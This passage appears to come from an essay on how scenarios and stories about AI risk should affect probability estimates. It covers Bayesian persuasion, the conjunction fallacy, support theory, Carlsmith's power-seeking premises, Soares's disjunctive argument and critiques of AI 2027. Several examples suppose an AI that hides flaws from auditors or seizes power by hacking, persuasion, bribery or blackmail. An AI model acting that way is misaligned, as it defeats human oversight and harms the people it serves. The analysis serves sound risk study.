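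The judge acquits all 100 defendants if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30 guilty ones if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that reports guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A report of guilt then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / (3/7), or 7/3, which raises the odds of guilt from 3/7 to 1. At those odds the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, even though she reasons correctly and knows what the prosecutor was trying to do.

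Bayes' rule does limit him. Averaged over everything the investigation might find, the judge's belief must equal the belief she started with:

**0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%**

The prosecutor can't make the judge more suspicious on average. He can only arrange for her suspicion to rise just enough to convict in some cases and fall sharply in the rest, where she would have acquitted anyway. The same rule applies to a reader of AI scenarios. If every scenario leaves her more worried, however good or bad it is, she is giving the scenarios too much weight.

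Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot conceal or distort a result once he has it. Someone writing a blackout story can leave the rescue version unpublished, so their model fits scripted tests better, provided the researchers publish whatever the AI model does. But it helps explain how weak evidence can change a decision. A regulator who would order new audits at a risk of 10.4% would act on the story that raised her estimate from 10% to 10.5%, and a writer who knew her threshold would have good reason to try to push her estimate past it.

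### What a failed attempt is worth

The figures of 0.95 and 0.90 also imply that a capable writer fails to produce a coherent blackout story with probability 0.05 if the risk is real and 0.10 if it is not. Her failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers a 10% estimate to about 5.3%, a change more than nine times as large as her success would have caused. The reader's estimates after success and failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average 10%, so only the unlikely outcome can move the estimate far.

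The same asymmetry applies to stories about plans that work. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, says in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) that being unable to write a plausible story in which a policy succeeds is "a big red flag", but that writing one is not enough to show that the policy is good.

How strongly a failure to describe a plausible way for a plan to succeed counts against the plan depends on who tried. Suppose a reader thinks an auditing plan is as likely to be sound as unsound. A hostile reviewer who honestly tries to describe a plausible way for it to succeed has a 0.6 probability of failing if the plan is unsound and 0.1 if it is sound. A sympathetic author, who is more inventive on the plan's behalf, has a 0.2 probability of failing if it is unsound and 0.01 if it is sound.

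| Result of the attempt | Probability if the plan is unsound | Probability if it is sound | Likelihood ratio for "unsound" | Reader's new probability that it is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile reviewer finds no success | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 86% |
| Hostile reviewer finds a success | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 31% |
| Sympathetic author finds no success | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 95% |
| Sympathetic author finds a success | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 45% |

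A success story from a supporter moves the reader only from 50% to 45%, so it is hardly worth reading. The same story from an opponent moves her to 31%. The most damaging result is a supporter trying to write a success story and failing, but readers seldom hear about this because a company that can't describe its own plan working has a strong reason not to say so.

An opponent's failure has a different weakness because he can fake it. A reviewer who wants the plan rejected can spend ten minutes on it and report that he found no way for it to work. If he would do that whether or not the plan was sound, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 from 6. His failure is evidence only if there is some sign that he tried, such as the paths he considered and where each one failed.

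Most attempts fall between success and failure, and a weak story from a strong writer is also informative. In the discussion below his essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence should rise with each point the clever arguer makes and drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because the listener then knows that he has nothing more to add. Another commenter pointed out that confidence can fall sooner if the arguer opens with bad points, since people usually begin with their best. A thin, strained scenario from a well-funded team should therefore leave a reader less convinced than she was before reading it.

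### Facts and arguments inside the story

One objection to these small ratios is that people learn facts from stories. The blackout story might be the first place a reader hears that the auditors never test the software above 80% of the lines' rated load. That fact could matter a lot, and the ratio of 1.06 doesn't include it.

It is possible to count the fact and the story separately. Let F be the fact about the test plan, which the reader has checked. The rules of probability split the combined evidence into two factors:

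**P(E, F | H) / P(E, F | not H) = [P(F | H) / P(F | not H)] × [P(E | F, H) / P(E | F, not H)]**

The first factor is the weight of the fact. Suppose that if auditors usually miss hidden flaws (H), 60% of test plans have such a gap, and if they usually catch them, 20% do. The ratio is 3, which raises the reader's probability for H from 10% to 25%. The second factor is what the story adds once she knows the fact. Given such a gap, a capable writer would succeed with probability 0.97 if H is true and perhaps 0.95 if it is false, a ratio of 1.02, which raises her probability to 25.4%. A one-line email about the test plan would have raised it almost as much, and if she already knew about the gap, she should not count it again when it appears in a story.

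The author also chose which fact to mention. Suppose she went through 20 features of the audit looking for a gap, and each independently had a 10% chance of one in a weak audit and a 5% chance in a good one. She would then be 1.37 times as likely to find at least one gap in a weak audit as in a good one. If she had picked a single feature at random, she would have been twice as likely. A saboteur could use the gap either way, but finding it by searching is weaker evidence about the rest of the audit.

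Arguments need different treatment because ordinary readers, unlike a perfect reasoner, have not already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. A reader might know that the tests stop at 80% and that lines run close to their limits on hot days, but never have connected the two facts. If a story leads her to connect them, she should correct the probability of the step she had misjudged and recalculate the total. She should not multiply the total by a further factor for the plot.

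Writers can learn from their own stories in the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that writing a complete scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed. The AI Futures Project gives an example from a later scenario, in which the writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. They realised that a robust agreement would need technology for verifying compliance, much of which did not exist, so they changed their policy priorities. Anyone can check that reasoning without reading the scenario. To make the plot work, they also added a crash programme to develop the technology, but its inclusion is no evidence that such a programme would succeed.

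None of this justifies ignoring unwelcome stories. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every disagreeable argument as filtered. People who know a subject well enough to be annoyed by an argument usually know the best points on their own side already, so they have no reason to assume the author is hiding new ones. A grid engineer who reads about the untested loads should give them close to full weight, but a minister who has read nothing else about auditing should first find out what the auditors do well.

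## How added detail changes a scenario's probability

Setting the power-grid story on a hot day in July adds nothing to its argument but lowers its probability. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model hides a flaw, a 50% chance that the auditors then miss it, a 90% chance that the operator then puts the software into service, and a 60% chance that overloaded lines then cause a blackout. The chance that all four happen is the product of these figures, 2.7%. If 40% of such blackouts would happen in July, the chance of one in July is about 1.1%. Naming the region would lower it further. An added detail can never raise the probability, because every July blackout is also a blackout.

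The general rule for a story with n steps is:

**P(A₁ and A₂ and ... and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × ... × P(Aₙ | all earlier steps)**

If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The scenario probably won't happen as described, even though each step is likely.

This doesn't make the ending unlikely. If the engineer removes July from the story, the region still loses power, and her estimate returns to 2.7%. Removing the auditors' mistake, however, prevents the blackout. An assumption is *load-bearing* if removing it changes the ending. To estimate how likely the ending is, a critic should multiply only the probabilities of the load-bearing steps. Multiplying the probabilities of every date and company name in *AI 2027* would give only the tiny chance that events follow that exact script.

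Adding detail generally makes a single scenario less likely, but an outcome that several scenarios share is more likely than any one of them. Suppose there are five independent ways for the grid to fail, each with a 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The total depends on whether the five are independent. It would be 5% if they always happened together and 25% if no two could happen together.

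### Why a longer forecast can look more likely

Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, but people often judge that it does. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who once joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. The second answer only adds detail to the first, but 85% chose it as more probable.

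They also tested forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events that might happen in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that would drown that many. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake.

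Professional forecasters did worse. That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave a 0.47% chance, more than three times as high, that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations.

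Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the causal link between the two events. A break in relations would be quite likely if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and they suggest that this high conditional probability raises people's estimate that both events will happen. In another of their experiments, which supports this explanation, 58% of people said a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the equivalent choice when the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man. AI scenarios contain many causal links, which good writers work hard on.

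The forecasters have a reasonable defence. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and anyone who had not thought of an invasion learned of a possible cause from the longer question. Professional analysts are unlikely to have overlooked Poland in 1982, when it was under martial law, but it may not have come to mind as they filled in a questionnaire. This defence doesn't apply to the students who answered the Linda question, since they saw both answers side by side.

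On this defence, a persuasive scenario can correct a reader's estimate when it was too low. If the Polish invasion convinces her that 0.14% was too low for a break in relations, she should raise that figure to at least 0.47%, because the break could also happen in other ways. But if she thinks the detailed story is more likely than its ending, she has made a mistake somewhere. Counting cases makes the mistake easier to catch. If the engineer imagines 1,000 power grids and expects blackouts in 27, she is unlikely to expect July blackouts in 40.

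In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds to a prediction about technology. Tversky and Kahneman gave a broader warning about scenarios. They thought that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination and establish that something is feasible, but that people who rely mainly on them to estimate probability will find detailed scenarios too likely. They also expected such people to favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing.

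### Describing an event by its parts

Tversky later worked with Derek Koehler on a more general account, which they published as *Support Theory* (1994). Its central idea is that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If H is the description someone is judging and A is the alternative, then:

**judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))**

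Support is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Suppose a minister's support is 2 for "a blackout" and 8 for "no blackout", so she puts the risk at 2/10, or 20%. An adviser then asks her about "a blackout caused by a hidden flaw, a stolen password, a failed update or anything else". This is the same event, but the list reminds her of more evidence, so her support for it rises to 4 and her estimate to 4/12, or 33%. If the adviser also listed the ways operators keep the power on, and that raised her support for "no blackout" to 12, her estimate would fall to 4/16, or 25%. Tversky and Koehler called breaking a description into such a list *unpacking*.

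Doctors also judge a set of possibilities to be more likely when some of them are named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a patient with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put 50% on the last. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They put a total of 69% on those three conditions and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

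In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each judged one of four outcomes, only one of which could happen:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

When the researchers offered medical students only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the average probabilities added up to 99%. People evidently overrated the outcomes a question spelled out and underrated those it left vague. However, *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below 100% for two-outcome questions and proposes a revised theory.

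Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. Few AI scenarios do this. A writer who describes five separate catastrophes but groups every other future under "things go well" has described only one side in detail. The same is true of a company that lists six safeguards and one "residual risk".

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same effect among people who were meant to learn from scenarios. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from political experts over almost 20 years. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones, and found that the foxes were better forecasters. Consultants often recommend scenario exercises to reduce overconfidence, so Tetlock had his experts do one.

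Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec was debating independence. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' probabilities for the basic question added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then split the possibilities into more specific scenarios that combined election results, referendums, economic downturns and degrees of hostility. The experts' probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09.

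Scaling the probabilities back until they add up to 100% fixes the total but leaves the proportions distorted. Suppose an expert starts with 20% for a breakup of Canada and 80% for unity. After she imagines many kinds of breakup, her probabilities for them add up to 78%, while unity stays at 80%. Scaling the total from 158% to 100% puts a breakup at about 49%, more than twice her original figure, although she has learned nothing new about Quebec.

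Something like this seems to have happened to the foxes. Collins reports that after the exercise and the adjustment, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* that the experts had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and that foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. Canada is still one country, but a single outcome can't show that 20% was a better forecast than 49%. According to LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review that shares the book's title, the evidence that scenario exercises make forecasts less accurate is limited. The incoherent totals are harder to dispute, because no outcome could make probabilities that add up to 1.58 correct. LeCompte also reports that more detail increased the excess. Almost every published AI scenario is about change, and LeCompte reports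 that scenarios of change inflated estimates more than scenarios in which things stayed the same.

### What people miss when a branch is missing

Support theory also implies that people will underestimate the probability of whatever a list leaves out. Engineers had reason to worry about this before the theory existed, because they use *fault trees*, diagrams that divide the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested for this problem in their 1978 study, *Fault Trees*.

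One study used a tree diagram of reasons a car might not start, with branches for the battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also adjusted too little, although they did better than people who knew less about cars. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches but still did not adjust completely.

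The mechanics had seen hundreds of cars that would not start, but nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence to help them think of a fourth route to extinction after reading RAND's three. The Existential Risk Observatory was therefore right to complain about the short list, and its complaint also applies to lists of defences. Someone who reads six stories about AI escaping human control, none of which mentions a bank freezing the AI's accounts, will probably not think of that defence.

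### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, examines the risk that AI systems with aims their makers did not intend will seek power over people and cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines this as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He breaks the argument for this risk into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

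| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
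| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022, about a year after he first made the report public, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

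Small shifts in the premises can produce a large change in the total. Six equal premises that multiply to 5.1% would each be about 61%, and raising each to about 68% would bring the total to 10%. Few people can tell a 61% chance from a 68% chance when judging something that has never happened, so the total is much less certain than any single premise. The six figures are still useful because a reader who disagrees can see that doubling the 40% for the third premise would double the total, while raising the last premise to 100% would hardly change it.

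Carlsmith's 5% also covers only one family of dangers, those from AI systems that seek power. He says there are "lots of other ways to be worried about AI". If terrorists used AI to make a plague, for example, that would not count towards his total. A reader who quotes the figure as the risk from AI as a whole overlooks these other dangers, just as people overlooked the branches missing from the pruned fault tree.

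### Do long chains understate the risk?

Yudkowsky, who had warned about the details futurists add to their scenarios, later named the opposite error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. A person can make almost anything look improbable by listing many stages it must pass through and giving each a moderate probability. His example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage and arrived at an overall chance of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

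One success doesn't refute a 2% forecast, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Yudkowsky also identified three ways such a calculation goes wrong.

People forget to update on the earlier stages. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage 95% of the time, and a 60% chance that he is weak and passes each stage 20% of the time. Viewed from the start, his chance of passing any one stage is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20, which is 50%. Six independent stages at 50% give 1.6%. But a candidate who has passed three stages is almost certainly strong, so the correct figure is:

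**0.4 × 0.95⁶ + 0.6 × 0.20⁶ ≈ 29%**

The same could happen in the power-grid story. A model that passed one audit despite a hidden flaw is probably good at hiding flaws, so it is more likely than the average model to pass the next.

People also avoid extreme figures. They may give a step 80% because it feels more cautious, even when the right figure is 99%. Over six such steps, this lowers the total from 94% to 26%, and splitting the argument into more steps increases the error. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto a different set of claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A reader who added this to Carlsmith's list as a seventh premise, at 80%, would cut his total from 5.1% to 4.1%. But if AI systems have already taken power from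 all of humanity, it is hard to believe that none of them knew what they were. Given the other six premises, the probability of the seventh should be close to 100%, and adding it should barely change the total.

Finally, the event may be possible without every stage. If Trump could have won the nomination after failing one of Silver's six tests, multiplying the probabilities of passing each test would have given too low an estimate, however well Silver had judged them.

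A chain of conditional probabilities can give too low a total if the writer doesn't fully imagine the earlier premises being true or avoids high figures. Those are good reasons to check a chain, but they don't show that Carlsmith's total is too low. He correctly states each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises hold, though he may not have fully imagined those circumstances. Two of his six figures are 80% or higher, so he was willing to use high ones. Learning that an earlier stage has happened can also make a later one less likely. Carlsmith's fifth probability assumes that AI systems have already done enormous damage, which is evidence that they are dangerous but would also frighten governments into acting. Someone who raises every later probability because "the AI must be strong" has left out the government response.

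Readers can check a multi-step estimate by estimating the same thing with fewer steps. Carlsmith's last four figures multiply to about a 10% chance of catastrophe, given that people can build such systems and have strong reasons to. A reader who accepts all four figures but would have said 40% if asked directly holds conflicting beliefs. Her figures for the steps may be too low, or her direct estimate may be too high because the word "catastrophe" brought a few vivid stories to mind. Averaging the two numbers would not identify the error, so she has to examine her reasons for each.

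### Does ruin need one failure or several?

Nate Soares objects to the argument's structure rather than its figures. His 2022 essay "AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)" argues that a good outcome requires many things to go right. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) World conditions have to allow someone to use AI well, researchers have to solve the technical problem of giving it the right aims, and the organisations that build it have to be run well enough to use the solution. If any of these is missing, he expects ruin. If each has an illustrative 50% chance, the chance of a good outcome is only 12.5%.

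The form of the calculation is valid, but Yudkowsky's objection applies to it too. Soares's conditions are stages required for *success*, and they are probably correlated, since a world with sensible governments is also more likely to have well-run AI companies. If readers assign probabilities that are too low to the steps towards disaster, they may do the same for the steps towards safety.

It is better to choose between the two shapes by asking how the safeguards are connected. Suppose a power grid has three safeguards that fail independently, each with a 20% chance of failing. If any one of them can prevent a blackout, all three must fail to cause one, and the risk is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the grid needs all three to work, a single failure causes a blackout, and the risk is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, even though each safeguard is just as reliable as before.

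Safeguards that look independent may also fail together. If the same AI wrote the software for an audit, a monitoring program and an emergency shutdown, the three provide much less protection than three independent safeguards would.

Paths to disaster can have a common cause as well, and this limits how far Soares's argument can go. Suppose someone lists five ways for an AI to seize power: by hacking, persuasion, bribery, blackmail or the use of robots. She gives each a 5% chance and, treating them as independent, arrives at 23%. But all five require an AI that wants power in the first place. If the chance of that is 10%, and each method would then work half the time, each path still has a 5% chance. The total is now:

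**0.10 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 9.7%**

However many methods she adds, the probability can't exceed 10%. A long list of methods is therefore a good answer to someone who says that an AI would want power but couldn't get it, but a separate argument is needed for someone who doubts that the AI would want power.

Carlsmith and Soares disagree most about what happens after an early failure. Carlsmith's fifth premise leaves a 60% chance that people stop power-seeking systems before people permanently lose control, and he says he focuses less than some writers on an extremely rapid rise in AI capabilities. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that a superintelligence would not let people recover from the first serious failure. If they are right, one early failure is enough for ruin. If AI improves slowly enough for people to notice and repair a failure, ruin requires a failure followed by a series of failed repairs,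 and multiplying the probabilities of these steps is correct.

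## How writing or reading a story changes belief

The probabilities that Carlsmith and Soares multiply are judgments, and people often judge how likely an event is by trying to imagine it. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that imagining an event tends to make it seem more likely. A scenario could therefore make the events it describes seem more likely to anyone who writes or reads it, even if it contains no evidence.

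### Judging by imagination

In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky described a rule of thumb called the *simulation heuristic*. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) explains that people using it judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can construct scenarios that lead to it. An engineer who quickly thinks of three ways a hidden flaw could cause a blackout will rate blackouts as more likely than a colleague who struggles to think of one. The rule often works, because common events tend to be easy to picture. It misleads people when an event is easy to picture for another reason, such as because a good writer has just described it.

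*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two early experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. Asking some students to also explain the event they had imagined made no further difference.

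Hope might explain some results like these. In a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe than those who had read an information packet. Perhaps imagining it made them want it. But the same researchers also asked people to imagine being arrested for a crime, and those people came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Hope probably doesn't explain that result, since few people want to be arrested.

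Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who imagine an event temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it could account for what they know. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh evidence and what information they look for. Someone reading the power-grid story assumes the blackout happens and starts to notice details that fit it, such as the heat and the auditors' limited tests. She is less likely to wonder how many flaws the same auditors caught last year.

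On this account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should raise their confidence in it. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork, in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, found large overestimates even without asking anyone to imagine or explain anything. They showed 30 students pairs of Hebrew words and asked what percentage of people would say the second word if they heard the first and had to give the first response that came to mind. An English equivalent is the percentage who say "light" on hearing "lamp". The students' estimates averaged 49.6%, but the true average was 9.4%. For pairs with a true figure of about 4%, they guessed about 62%.

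Koriat and colleagues think the second word draws attention to the aspects of the first word that fit it. Readers of a scenario face the same kind of question, such as how likely a blackout is given a model that has learned to pass audits. Word association is very different from predicting blackouts, and overestimates about blackouts may be much smaller. Word pairs are useful to study because researchers know the right answers, which they rarely do for questions about advanced AI.

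### Why authors and readers may differ

Authors spend far longer than readers imagining a scenario, so they may believe it more. Explaining an event can have lasting effects on belief. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment in which people who had explained a theory were still more confident in it a week later. In another, people who explained why they might succeed at a set of anagrams became more confident that they would.

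But an author also thinks about endings she does not use. In *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, Koehler and Harvey (1997) gave people the outlines of 60 countries, with clues such as population and literacy rate, and asked them to name each one. The guessers were right 32% of the time and gave their answers an average probability of 38%. Observers who saw the same clues and guesses gave those answers an average probability of 50%. Koehler and Harvey had expected observers to be more confident, because someone who produces an answer has usually considered several others, while an observer sees only the one chosen.

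The same may be true of *AI 2027*. Its authors explored many branches before publishing, so they may have been less confident in the story they chose than some readers were.

The gap shrank when people guessed the dates of historical events, and it reversed when they had to bring some quantity into a desired range, as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. In that task, the decision-makers were more confident than the people watching. A company that designs safeguards and then writes a story about how they work is in a similar position to the decision-makers. If these results carry over, readers of a forecast are at greater risk of overconfidence than its author, but the reverse is true when authors describe their own safety plans.

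Readers may also mistake an author's influence on them for independent agreement. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, asked students to date 100 historical events, such as the founding of the Hudson's Bay Company. Some students wrote down their own guess before seeing another student's, while others saw the other student's guess first. Both groups then judged the probability that the true date fell within a certain range of the other student's guess.

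By this point both groups had the same information, but those who first saw the guess gave it an average of 53.1%, while those who had committed to their own answer gave it 48.1%. The true figure was 18.5%. In a second experiment the gap was slightly smaller, at 54.3% to 50.9%.

It can be sensible to learn from someone else's estimate, so in a third experiment Koehler and Beauregard tried to separate such learning from unnoticed influence. They told students who had seen the other guess to write down what they would have said without it. The typical answer was still only 20 years from the other student's guess, compared with 55 years for students who had answered before seeing it. People evidently could not work out what they would have guessed on their own. They then seem to have taken the closeness of the two answers as a sign that the other student was right.

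Koehler and Beauregard showed people only a date, with no story, and the difference in confidence was modest. Still, a reader who wants to know how much *AI 2027* changed her mind would do well to write down her forecast before she opens it, because afterwards she may not be able to tell what she would have thought.

### Losing oneself in a story

Psychologists call absorption in a story *transportation*. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, defined it as a combination of attention, mental imagery and feeling focused on the events of the story. They suggested that absorbed readers become less aware of facts that contradict the story and less inclined to argue with it. They measured transportation by asking readers how far they agreed with 15 statements, such as "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended".

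In their first experiment, Green and Brock had 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death. They told half the students that it was a newspaper report and the other half that it was a short story. The most absorbed readers thought such stabbings more common than the least absorbed did. They also tended to favour tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, although this difference was only marginally significant. Students who thought the story was fiction were just as absorbed as those who thought it was news, and their beliefs were much the same.

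This may be why the disclaimer in Citrini's preface did so little to calm investors.

The first experiment could not show that absorption changed anyone's beliefs, because people who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. To check this, Green and Brock asked 50 students for their opinions several weeks before the students read the story. Those opinions did not predict how absorbed the students became. In a later experiment, the researchers gave readers instructions designed to reduce absorption, and those readers' beliefs were less in line with the story.

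Absorption also depends on what the reader already knows. *Narrative Transportation*, a recent review (Green and Appel, 2024), says that absorption is less complete than the original theory suggested, and that readers keep thinking about their own lives as they read. If their experience contradicts the story, they may become critical and stop being absorbed. A grid engineer who knows that operators can disconnect an overloaded line by hand would probably start questioning the blackout story instead of staying absorbed in it.

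The average effect of stories on belief is small. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined 37 studies of beliefs with 7,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it. If one randomly chosen person has read the story and another has not, the reader's belief will be closer to the story's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes and 0.23 for behaviour, though only five studies measured behaviour. Results were mixed on whether it mattered that a story was fictional.

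Other pooled results are even weaker. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* covers 25 studies with 9,330 participants and reports a correlation of 0.063. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. Most AI scenarios are printed text, so they may barely change a typical reader's views. But these averages are a poor guide to unusual cases. A scenario that reaches millions of people can matter even if it persuades only a few, provided some of them manage large funds or advise a president.

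### Vivid stories about AI

A survey experiment with 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia tested whether vividness affects concern about AI. The researchers drafted short stories with ChatGPT and edited them. The stories covered several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. For each risk, there was one version about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Each participant read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

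Concern rose after every story, but significantly more when the story had an individual victim. Participants also found those versions more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the larger increase. The most compelling story, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was also the only one set in a hypothetical future. The others drew on news reports.

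This is fairly good evidence that vivid stories make people more concerned about AI, at least immediately afterwards. It does not show that they make people's concern more accurate. The nerve-agent story could have corrected one reader who was too relaxed and misled another who was already too worried, and both would have counted as successes. The researchers took no position on whether increasing concern is good. More generally, stories may be no more persuasive than statistics. Other researchers pooled 65 direct comparisons of the two, with 13,113 participants, and found no significant difference.

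Some risks are also easier to write about through individual victims. A writer can give a person poisoned by a nerve agent a name and a family, but extinction would have billions of victims and has not happened. If readers judge risks by the most vivid story they have read, they may worry too much about harms that suit a short story and too little about other harms.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem, which he called *good-story bias*, in a 2002 paper on existential risks. If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. Bostrom pointed out that hardly any films show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning, because this would be dull to watch. Heroes fighting off an invasion make a better film, even if sudden extinction is more likely. The bias can therefore make people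 underestimate some dangers and overestimate others. It might also make a scenario with a clear villain and a last chance to stop him seem more likely than a slow accumulation of small mistakes.

In 2007, Yudkowsky named another mistake, *generalising from fictional evidence*. He had noticed that when he brought up advanced AI, people often responded by mentioning a film or Isaac Asimov's robot stories. They knew these were fiction but reasoned from them as though they were precedents. Someone who opposes a new auditing rule because "that didn't stop the blackout" in the power-grid story is making the same mistake, since the rule failed there because the story's writer decided it would.

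### Is *AI 2027* carried by its storytelling?

Marcus argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the scenario persuades readers mostly through narrative technique rather than forecasting. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify the techniques.

One of his examples is the series of increasingly capable AI systems from Agent-1 to Agent-5. Marcus complains that readers never learn in any detail how OpenBrain builds them. Agent-2 improves because data centres full of its copies produce training data day and night. Marcus replies that such data has helped most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that nobody knows how to produce it for questions such as what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. At another point the story moves from the technology to the White House, where the president has seen an early version of Agent-3. Readers learn that Agent-3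 exists through the reactions of important people, and may not notice how little is explained. Marcus also thinks that the citations and interactive graphs make a thriller look like science.

Marcus's best evidence comes from the story's appendix, which gives forecasts from three sources of when AI will be able to program better than any person. All three forecasts include a chance that this happens much later than 2027, and by Marcus's reading only one puts the chance of it happening by 2027 as high as 50%. A story has to choose one date, so someone who reads only the story could easily miss how uncertain its authors were.

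Marcus is less convincing when he calculates the probability of the scenario's darker ending. He assumes it requires eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, which gives a probability of about 4 in 100 billion. But an AI that excelled at AI research would make several of the later developments more likely.

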